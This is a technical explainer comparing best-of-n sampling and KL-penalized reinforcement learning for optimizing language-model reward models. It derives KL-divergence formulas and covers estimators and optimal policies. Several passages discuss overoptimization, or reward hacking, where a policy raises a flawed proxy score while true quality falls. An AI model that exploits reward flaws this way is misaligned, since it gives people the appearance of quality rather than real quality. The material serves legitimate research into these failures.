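# Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning as ways to optimize a reward model

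## What are the two ways of optimizing a reward model?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a language model's response to it and returns a number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers have two standard ways of using these scores to get better responses from an existing model. Best-of-n sampling draws several responses to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Both methods can start from the same model and use the same scores, but they differ in how much compute they need, how far they shift responses from those of the starting model, and how they fail when the scores are flawed.

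RL against a reward is part of post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three parts: instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference fine-tuning, which relies on human judgments of quality; and RL on tasks where a program can check the answer. Best-of-n needs no training and works on a finished model when someone prompts it.

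### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in y. In RL, π is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions.

In RL, an action can be a single token or the whole response. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for treating the whole response as one action, because the reward arrives only when the text is complete. That choice also makes RL easy to compare with best-of-n, which picks among whole responses. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the resulting problem as a contextual bandit, in which the policy receives a prompt, takes one action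 and gets one reward, and the next prompt is unrelated to the last.

The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before any optimization against the reward. Usually it has already had some fine-tuning on human-written examples.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one, so most preference data consists of pairs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. To turn choices into scores, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It makes the probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depend only on the difference between their rewards r:

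$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. To fit the reward model, developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the annotators' actual choices.

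According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), the formula assumes that each response has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and picks whichever response comes out higher, and that the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. If the difference followed a Gaussian distribution, the formula would be different. A typical response also appears in only one comparison, so the network has to infer scores from features of the text, and it can pick up the wrong ones. Stiennon's team asked people to improve summaries by editing them. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the team's larger reward model preferred it less than two thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about three quarters of the time.

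### What the number does and does not fix

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change its predictions. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons determine scores only up to an additive constant, and only among items that the comparisons connect. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so in principle every prompt has its own free constant. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore weak evidence that the first response is better. Researchers set the zero by convention. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shift each reward model so that the starting policy's average reward is zero.

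Adding a constant to every reward affects neither method, but rescaling the rewards can change the result of RL. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any strictly increasing function of the true reward would work equally well. This is true for best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, and for a policy that is free to put all its probability on the top response. But RL on language models usually weighs the average reward against a penalty for moving away from π_ref, so the size of the gaps between rewards also matters. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which responses best-of-n returns, but in RL it has the same effect as reducing the penalty to a tenth.

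*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) shows this effect in training. A transformation that flattens high rewards gave substantially better results than the raw scores when the aim was a model both helpful and harmless. One can also discard the reward's arbitrary scale and use the reward quantile, the fraction of reference responses to the same prompt that score no higher than the given one. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that no strictly increasing transformation of the reward changes this quantile. If ties never occur, the quantiles of reference responses are also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every prompt and reward model.

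A verifiable reward avoids the fitting problem. It comes from a check, such as a unit test on a program or a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem, and is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 also shows immediately that no response could be better, which an ordinary bandit reward does not show. The main difficulty is finding a passing response, since a model that rarely solves a problem gets a long run of zeros. Liu and colleagues note that verifiable rewards don't measure helpfulness, safety or tone, so they supplement human preferences rather than replace them.

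### Best-of-n, step by step

For a prompt x and a chosen number n:

1. Draw n responses independently from π_ref.
2. Score each response with the reward.
3. Return the response with the highest score and discard the others.

Suppose π_ref gives a good response to some prompt half the time, and the reward is higher for good responses than for bad ones. Best-of-2 fails only if both draws are bad, so it returns a good response 75% of the time. Best-of-4 does so about 94% of the time. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but it behaves like a new policy because its outputs for a given prompt follow a different distribution from π_ref's. We can compare this distribution with that of a policy trained with RL.

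Best-of-n entered this literature in 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues described it in an appendix to their summarization paper as "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning". They used it with n between 8 and 512 to produce summaries for their labelers to compare, and with n up to 2,048 to study how far one can optimize a metric. Gao and colleagues later went up to 60,000. These are research settings, and the compute required grows in proportion to n. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed roughly 700 hours of A100 GPU time to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

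Best-of-n sampling is also called rejection sampling or reranking. The name "rejection sampling" can be confusing, because Lambert and others use it for a training method that fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring responses.

### One policy-gradient update

RL looks for weights θ that make the average reward of the policy π_θ high. In a policy-gradient method, the current model writes some responses, the reward scores them, and the training program changes the weights slightly so that the better responses become more probable and the worse ones less so. Then the changed model writes new responses and the cycle repeats. The oldest version, REINFORCE, moves the weights along

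$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ (R(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

The term ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) is the direction in which moving the weights raises the log-probability of response y fastest. R(x,y) is the reward, and b is a baseline, a typical reward used for comparison. The step raises the probability of the response if R is greater than b and lowers it if R is less than b. As long as b does not depend on the response, subtracting it makes the estimate less noisy without changing the average direction. For the same reason, adding a constant to every reward does not harm RL.

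When the model writes several responses to each prompt, a good baseline takes almost no extra computation. In the leave-one-out version that Ahmadian and colleagues recommend, the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. If one of four attempts at a mathematics problem is correct, that attempt has reward 1 and baseline 0, so its weight in the formula is 1. Each wrong attempt has reward 0 and baseline 1/3, so its weight is −1/3. If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

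Two descendants of REINFORCE are the most widely used in the literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adds a clip and a second network. The clip removes the incentive to push a token's probability far from its value under a recent copy of the policy. The second network predicts the reward from a partial response, and its prediction serves as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, keeps the clip but drops the second network. Its baseline is the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt.

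It is debatable how much PPO's additions to the plain formula matter. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters and smaller on human preferences, PPO's clip took effect less than 5% of the time, and REINFORCE-style training beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3% in win rate. The plain formula therefore describes RL reasonably well, at least for this kind of training.

Most versions for human preferences also subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

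$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The more training has raised a response's probability above its original value, the larger the penalty subtracted from its reward. Stiennon and colleagues use this penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. In three of their PPO runs against the same reward model, the policy drifted 3.8 nats from its starting point with β at 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19.0 nats at 0.05.

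### Measuring distance and quality

The nat is the unit of KL divergence when one uses natural logarithms. KL divergence measures how far an optimized policy π has moved from π_ref:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each with probability 0.5, and the optimized policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The KL divergence of the optimized policy from the reference policy is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. If the optimized policy always answered A, the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If it always answered A and the reference policy gave A with probability only 0.001, the divergence would be log 1000, or about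 6.9 nats. If the reference policy never gave A, the divergence would be infinite. We estimate the KL divergence of an RL policy by sampling responses from it and averaging the log ratio of their probabilities under the two policies, but for best-of-n there is a formula that depends only on n.

Win rate measures improvement as the probability that a response from the optimized policy beats one from the reference policy, with ties counting half. If A is the better response in the first example, the optimized policy wins when it draws A and the reference policy draws B, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The two policies draw the same response with probability 0.5, so ties add 0.25. The win rate is therefore 0.70, compared with 0.50 for an unchanged policy. The opponent varies between papers. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, report that people preferred their smaller RL model's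 summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time.

A win rate also depends on who judges the responses, so it helps to distinguish two kinds of reward. The proxy reward is the score that the method optimizes. The gold reward is whatever the experiment treats as true quality. In the summarization work, human labelers provided the gold reward. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Then they optimized the small models and measured how the large model's score changed. Coste and colleagues repeated the design with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate the disagreement among real annotators. Because the gold reward in both studies is itself a neural network, these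 experiments are better evidence about how proxy and gold rewards diverge than about what people would think of the responses. When optimization keeps raising the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls, researchers call it overoptimization, or reward hacking.

### Searching at the query or searching in training

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged. For every prompt, it generates n responses, scores them with the reward, and returns the best one. RL instead uses the reward to update the weights during training. This can take a lot of compute (about 320 GPU-days for the larger summarization model), but the trained model then generates only one response per prompt and no longer needs the reward. That advantage can be decisive for verifiable rewards, because a developer has the answers to the training problems but not to the questions users will ask.

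The two methods also differ in which responses they can reach. Best-of-n can only return a response that π_ref produces within n tries, and what it finds on one prompt does not affect any other. An RL update on one prompt changes weights used for all prompts, which can improve or worsen responses to the others. Because the next round of responses comes from the updated model, RL can also gradually reach responses that π_ref would almost never give, provided that some intermediate responses earn a reward. A natural test of the training is whether one response from the trained model does as well as the best of n from the model that supplied the training samples. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds the difference between the two expected rewards when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

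Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n sampling and PPO in 2020. At the same average reward, labelers judged the two methods' summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy had moved farther from the supervised model in KL divergence.

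## How far does best-of-n move the model from its starting point?

Comparing best-of-n with PPO at equal KL divergence requires a KL value for each. For best-of-n, the standard formula is:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Stiennon and colleagues used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n in 2020 to calculate the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model. Gao and colleagues took the formula from them to plot their best-of-n results on the same axis as their RL results. Researchers treated it as exact for several years, but it is an upper bound, very close to the true value for long, varied responses and sometimes far above it for short ones.

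### Deriving the formula

The derivation uses the reward quantile of a response, written u. Suppose for now that no two responses have the same reward and that each response has negligible probability. The quantiles of reference responses are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

1. The winner of n draws has a quantile of at most u only if all n draws do. The draws are independent, so the probability of this is uⁿ.
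2. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, n·uⁿ⁻¹. A single reference draw has density 1 at every quantile, so the ratio of the two densities is also n·uⁿ⁻¹.
3. Best-of-n selects on reward alone, so every response at quantile u has its probability multiplied by the same factor. Writing π_n for the best-of-n policy, π_n(y|x) = n·uⁿ⁻¹·π_ref(y|x).
4. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns:

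$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Integration by parts gives −1/n for the second integral, which produces the last step.

With n = 4, the factor is 4u³. A response at the very top becomes four times as likely, a response at the median becomes half as likely, and the break-even point is at u = 0.63, so the top 37% of responses gain probability and the rest lose it. As n grows, the group that gains shrinks:

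| n | log n | KL from the formula (nats) | Share of reference responses that become more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 50% |
| 8 | 2.08 | 1.20 | 26% |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 0.69% |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 0.018% |

For large n, the formula is almost exactly log n − 1. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives an intuition for the log n term. Best-of-n is roughly like sampling from the top 1/n of the distribution. If one keeps drawing until a response lands in some set, the KL divergence is minus the log of the set's probability, which for the top 1/64 is log 64, or 4.16 nats. Best-of-64 comes out about 1 nat lower because it returns the best of its 64 draws even when none is in the top 1/64, which happens more than a third of the time.

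KL grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so reaching large values takes a great many samples. Once n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.7 nats. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, RL typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach that point. The most aggressive of the three PPO runs described earlier reached 19.0 nats. By the formula, best-of-n would need almost 500 million samples per prompt to match it.

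### No reward in the formula, and a cap on the ratio

The reward determines which response is selected, but the formula for KL divergence depends only on n. Best-of-64 moves 3.17 nats from π_ref whether the reward model is excellent or poor. It would move just as far if the reward were an arbitrary number computed from the text's characters, as long as a given response always got the same number. KL divergence therefore measures how selective best-of-n is, and we need a separate measurement to find out whether the selection improved the responses. The value is also the same for every prompt, so averaging over prompts doesn't change it.

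The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never larger than n. This bound holds even without the assumptions about ties and probabilities, because best-of-n can only return a response that appears among the n draws, and the chance of its appearing is at most n times its chance in a single draw. If π_ref produces some response once in a million tries, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million, however high its reward. KL divergence is the average of the log of this factor, so it is at most log n.

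There is no similar limit on how rare a response can become. At n = 64, a response with median reward becomes more than 10¹⁷ times rarer. This barely affects the KL divergence, which averages over the responses that best-of-n returns, because best-of-n almost never returns that one. The KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over responses from π_ref, is n − 1 − log n, or about 59 nats at n = 64. A divergence of 3.17 nats therefore means that π_ref could plausibly have given the responses best-of-64 returns, but it doesn't imply that best-of-64 still returns most of what π_ref would.

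### What happens when responses repeat

The derivation assumes that no single response has a noticeable probability. *Measuring Goodhart's law* states this condition, and Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) make the same simplification in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* by treating responses as continuous. But text is discrete, so a model can write the same response twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is therefore only an upper bound on the true KL divergence.

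A simple example is a model with two possible responses, each with probability 1/2. The good response has reward 1 and the bad one has reward 0. Best-of-n returns the bad response only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With n = 8, best-of-n returns the good response with probability 255/256, and the true KL divergence is about 0.67 nats, while the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives 1.20. No n can push the true value above log 2, or 0.69 nats, because even always returning the good response only doubles its probability. The formula keeps growing, to 3.17 nats at n = 64 and 5.91 at n = 1,000, although the extra draws almost always repeat responses that were already drawn.

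For the general case, let F(y|x) be the probability that a reference response scores no higher than y, and F₋(y|x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If all rewards differ, best-of-n returns y exactly when every draw scores no higher than y and at least one draw is y itself. So the exact distribution is

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = F(y \mid x)^n - F_-(y \mid x)^n$$

Take three responses with reference probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, listed from worst to best. Under best-of-4 their probabilities become 0.3⁴ = 0.008, 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴ = 0.648 and 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344. The KL divergence is 0.45 nats, against 0.64 from the formula. (Ties lower the true value further, which matters for rewards that are only pass or fail.)

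The missing nats can be located by laying the responses along a line from 0 to 1 in order of reward, giving each an interval as long as its probability. Drawing a response is then the same as drawing a uniform random number and checking which interval it falls in. Best-of-n draws n numbers and keeps the largest, and the formula measures how far the distribution of that largest number has moved from uniform. Some of this movement is within intervals, since the largest number tends to fall toward the upper end of whichever interval it lands in. That movement doesn't affect the text, which depends only on the interval. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence is exactly this movement within intervals, summed over all of them.

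### How large the gap can be

Hidden movement is negligible when all the intervals are tiny. Beirami and colleagues make this precise with a bound:

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; 2n(n-1)\,e^{-H_2}, \qquad H_2 = -\log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^2$$

H₂ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, a measure of how varied the model's responses to a prompt are. The sum inside it, which equals e^(−H₂), is the probability that two independent draws are identical. Since n draws contain n(n−1)/2 pairs, the right-hand side is four times the expected number of identical pairs. The formula is therefore accurate when we don't expect any repeats among the n draws.

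If H₂ is 40 nats, which is modest for a long open-ended response, the gap is below a ten-millionth of a nat even at n = 60,000. This supports Gui and colleagues, who acknowledge the correction but argue that it hardly matters because a language model has so many possible responses, each with such a low probability. If H₂ is only 5 nats, the bound at n = 64 is about 54 nats, which is too large to be useful. The bound can also be very loose. With 10,000 equally likely responses and n = 100, it allows a gap of 2 nats, but the true gap is less than a thousandth of a nat. Beirami and colleagues calculate that, for equally likely responses, the true KL divergence follows the formula until n approaches the number of responses, then levels off.

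The formula can overstate the KL divergence by an arbitrarily large amount. Suppose the best possible response has probability ε under π_ref. Once n is much larger than 1/ε, best-of-n returns that response almost every time, so the KL divergence levels off at log(1/ε) while the formula keeps growing with log n. With ε = 0.001, the KL divergence levels off at 6.9 nats, and at n = 60,000 the formula overstates it by 3.1 nats.

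The true KL divergence can also rise in steps, while the formula rises smoothly. In one constructed example with 200 possible responses, the best three have probabilities of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1, from best to third-best. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns mostly the third-best response, and the KL divergence levels off near log 10, or 2.3 nats. It rises again when n reaches about 1,000 and the second-best response starts to appear, and once more around 100,000, when the best response does.

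Beirami and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters on four hand-picked prompts. For prompts with little variety in the answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20. One of their two rewards was the response's own log-likelihood under the model, which favors a large gap because the most likely response wins. They saw similar trends with the other reward, which favored short responses. The experiment shows that the gap occurs in a real model, but four prompts are too few to establish how common it is. I expect it mainly with factual questions, short answers and low sampling temperatures, all of which make repeats more likely.

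The correction favors best-of-n. If a paper plots reward or win rate against the formula's value, best-of-n actually achieves the plotted results at the same or a lower KL divergence. Newer papers have adopted the correction. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes the formula as an upper bound and says earlier work had claimed it was exact, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula as an inequality in a proof.

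### An estimate that allows for repeats

The exact distribution is of little practical use, because computing F and F₋ means knowing the reward and probability of every possible response. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only one extra number, the probability ε that π_ref gives to the response best-of-n returned. A language model can compute this directly. The estimate is

$$p \log\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\left[\log n - \frac{n-1}{n} + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)\right]$$

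where p = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ is the probability that at least one of the n draws is that response.

This estimate treats the returned response as the best one possible, occupying the interval from 1 − ε to 1. Under that assumption, the first term is the response's exact contribution to the KL divergence, which is its probability under best-of-n times the log of the factor by which best-of-n has raised that probability. The second term applies the continuous derivation to all lower-scoring responses. When ε is much smaller than 1/n, the estimate reduces to the standard formula. When ε is much larger than 1/n, it approaches log(1/ε). In the fair-coin example with n = 8, it gives 0.672 nats, against a true value of 0.668.

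The estimate always lies between zero and the standard formula's value, so it never overstates the KL divergence by more than the formula does. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate's average is never below the true KL divergence. They have no proof, but the conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical cases. The estimate can be noisy when best-of-n returns a common response on some runs and a rare one on others, so it is better to average it over several runs.

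### Selecting more than once, or less strictly

The cap of log n applies to a single selection among complete responses. Blockwise best-of-n selects repeatedly. It draws n continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the best, then draws n more from there, so it needs a reward that can score unfinished text. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most the standard formula times the expected number of blocks. For a 256-token response in blocks of 32, with n = 8, this bound is 8 × 1.20, or about 9.6 nats. Ordinary best-of-n would need roughly 41,000 complete responses for the formula to reach that value.

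Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, favoring those with higher rewards. Unlike in ordinary best-of-n, the sizes of the reward gaps affect the choice, so n alone does not determine the KL divergence. As n grows, the policy approaches a limit, and *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that at any finite n the policy is closer to π_ref than that limit is.

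### Measuring KL for a policy trained with RL

An RL policy has no formula like this. Its KL divergence depends on the reward, the penalty β, the learning rate, the number of updates and the network, so one has to measure it after training. Computing it exactly would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. The standard method is to average log ratios over sampled responses. Each response's log ratio is the sum, over its tokens, of the log-probability under the trained policy minus the log-probability under π_ref.

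The average is correct over many samples, but individual totals vary widely. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the true KL divergence is 0.37 nats, but a sample of A gives an estimate of 0.59 and a sample of B gives −1.61, even though a KL divergence is never negative.

John Schulman proposed a fix in 2020 that many RL libraries now use. It adds π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1 to each log ratio. The added term averages zero, and the sum is never negative. In the example, A now yields 0.14 and B yields 2.39, and the average is still 0.37. However, the added term is enormous when the trained policy produces a response that it now gives very rarely but π_ref gives often.

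Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive movie reviews using direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. With 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts, they found a KL divergence of 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the plain method gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while Schulman's version gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Schulman's version has no bias in theory, and Amini and colleagues attribute the error to numerical instability.

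The paper's own estimator replaces the log-probability difference at each sampled token with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position, computed over the whole vocabulary. The resulting estimate is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than the plain method's. It gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11. The models compute the full next-token distributions anyway, so the estimator adds little computation.

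The choice of estimator also affects training, since the KL penalty relies on the same kind of estimate. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the plain estimator and 18 with their own, less noisy one, using different values of β. Of the models with the highest reward for their KL divergence, 76% were trained with the less noisy estimator. The models were small and the task was simple, but the result suggests that some of the KL divergence in RL runs comes from measuring the penalty badly.

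All these methods need samples from the policy being measured. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, an implementation of Schulman's estimator, the result on tokens from any other source is still nonnegative but no longer estimates the KL divergence. This mistake is easy to make because training programs often reuse responses from a slightly older version of the policy. Amini and colleagues show how to correct for this by weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one.

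RL also has no built-in cap on how much more likely a response can become. PPO's clip doesn't impose one, because it compares the policy with a recent copy that is also updated, so changes can multiply from one update to the next. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. In the PPO run that drifted 19.0 nats, the average log ratio corresponds to a response becoming about 180 million times as likely. Some of that drift may be unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy's weights can change in ways that add KL divergence without raising the proxy or the gold reward, whereas best-of-n keeps equally scored responses in their original proportions.

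## What distribution of answers does each method aim for?

Two policies at the same KL divergence from π_ref can favor quite different responses. For both best-of-n and KL-penalized RL, a short formula gives the probability of each response when the method works perfectly.

### The optimum of KL-penalized RL

RL with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

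Let π be any distribution over responses, whether or not a network could produce it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the standard four-step derivation of the best π.

1. Define a candidate, with Z(x) chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

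2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z.
3. Substitute this into J. The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).
4. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So π\* is the only optimum.

This reweighting of π_ref by exp(r/β) is called exponential tilting. With β = 1, an extra point of reward makes a response about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. With β = 0.05, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. As β grows, π\* approaches π_ref, and as β shrinks toward zero, π\* concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without any penalty, the optimum gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response, if no other response ties with it. The model then loses its variety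 even if the reward is perfect and training explores every response. With the penalty, the formula for π\* follows Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence for a response.

### Best-of-n as RL on a different reward

If responses don't repeat, the corresponding formula for best-of-n is n·uⁿ⁻¹·π_ref(y|x), where u is the response's reward quantile. Gui and colleagues place both formulas in one family, in which π_ref is multiplied by a non-decreasing function of the reward. Both best-of-n and the RL optimum keep equally scored responses in their original proportions, so when a trained policy changes those proportions, the change comes from the training rather than the objective.

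The two formulas are even more closely related, because uⁿ⁻¹ = exp((n − 1) log u). This is exponential tilting with log u as the reward and 1/(n − 1) as β. The normalizing constant is the average of uⁿ⁻¹ over reference responses, which is 1/n, so dividing by it produces the factor n. Best-of-n is thus exactly the optimum of KL-penalized RL for the reward log u, with

$$\beta = \frac{1}{n-1}$$

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to train a model to imitate best-of-n. The equivalent β is 1 for best-of-2, 0.14 for best-of-8 and 0.016 for best-of-64, so drawing more samples has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty on a fixed reward.

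When responses can repeat, the identity needs a correction. Sessa and colleagues replace u with F, the probability that a reference response scores no higher, and add a term between 0 and (log n)/(n − 1) to log F. At n = 64 the term is at most 0.066. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* calculates that, without the correction and with d equally likely responses, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution is about n/(8(n − 2)d²). For n = 10 and d = 100, this is 0.000016 nats.

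The same paper proves that best-of-n matches the RL optimum for the *raw* reward only if the rewards of reference responses have a maximum b and the fraction of responses scoring at most r is exp((r − b)/s) for some scale s. The matching penalty is then β = s/(n − 1). Under this distribution, most responses score near the maximum, and the fraction below a given score halves each time that score drops by a fixed amount. Nothing in the way reward models are fitted produces this shape. If the scores followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the RL optimum would shift the whole curve up by 1/β without changing its width, while best-of-64 would give a curve centered about 2.3 above the original mean and less than half as wide.

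For very long responses, the two targets can become similar even with raw rewards. The paper assumes that each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones and that the total reward is a sum of local scores. Under these assumptions, if a response has m tokens and n grows as e^(mδ), the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the RL optimum with a KL budget of mδ nats goes to zero as m grows. The divergence for the whole response can still grow, but more slowly than m. The number of samples also grows exponentially with m, and a budget of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens needs about 22,000 samples.

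### Ranks against reward gaps

The table shows five invented responses, each with probability 20% under π_ref. Best-of-4 will often draw repeats from so few responses, so its column uses the exact distribution, Fⁿ − F₋ⁿ.

| Response | Reward | Best-of-4 | RL optimum, β = 1 | RL optimum if E's reward were 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.005% |
| B | 1 | 2.4% | 3.2% | 0.01% |
| C | 2 | 10.4% | 8.6% | 0.03% |
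| D | 3 | 28.0% | 23.4% | 0.09% |
| E | 4 | 59.0% | 63.6% | 99.9% |

With the original rewards, the two targets are similar. Both have a KL divergence of 0.61 nats from π_ref, and the RL optimum has a slightly higher average reward (3.45 against 3.43). Raising E's reward from 4 to 10 leaves the best-of-4 column unchanged, because E was already the best response. But the RL optimum now gives E almost all the probability, and its KL divergence rises to 1.60 nats, just below the maximum of log 5.

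A developer could compensate by raising β to about 3.7, which brings the KL divergence back to 0.61 nats. But E still gets about 70%, and A, the worst response, rises from 1.2% to nearly 5%. The outlier uses most of the KL budget, and the remaining tilt is too weak to separate the other four responses.

A response with an unusually high reward can dominate the RL optimum even when it is very rare under π_ref. Suppose π_ref gives some response once in a million tries, and its reward is 1 point higher than the reward shared by all other responses. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this response should win 73% of comparisons. At β = 0.05, its probability is multiplied by e²⁰ before normalization, so the RL optimum returns it 99.8% of the time. Best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million. This makes best-of-64 much safer if the high score is a mistake by the reward model, but it also means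 best-of-64 almost always misses the response when it really is better.

Best-of-n ignores the size of reward gaps, which is a drawback when the gaps are tiny. Suppose all the responses to a prompt have rewards within 0.01 of each other, so the best should beat the worst in at most 50.25% of comparisons. With β = 0.05, the RL optimum raises the probability of the best response relative to the worst by a factor of at most 1.22, so the policy barely moves from π_ref. Best-of-64 moves as far from π_ref as it would on a prompt with large reward differences. RL with a single β concentrates its changes on prompts where the rewards differ most. This is useful if the reward model's gaps are reliable, but harmful if the model is merely overconfident on some prompts.

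### Avoiding bad answers

The logarithm in log u makes best-of-n better at removing bad responses than at singling out excellent ones. A response at the median has log u = −0.69. Moving it to the top raises log u by 0.69, while moving it to the first percentile lowers log u by 3.9. With n = 64, best-of-n favors a response at quantile 0.99 over one at 0.98 by a factor of only 1.9, but it favors a response at 0.02 over one at 0.01 by a factor of 2⁶³, or about 9 × 10¹⁸.

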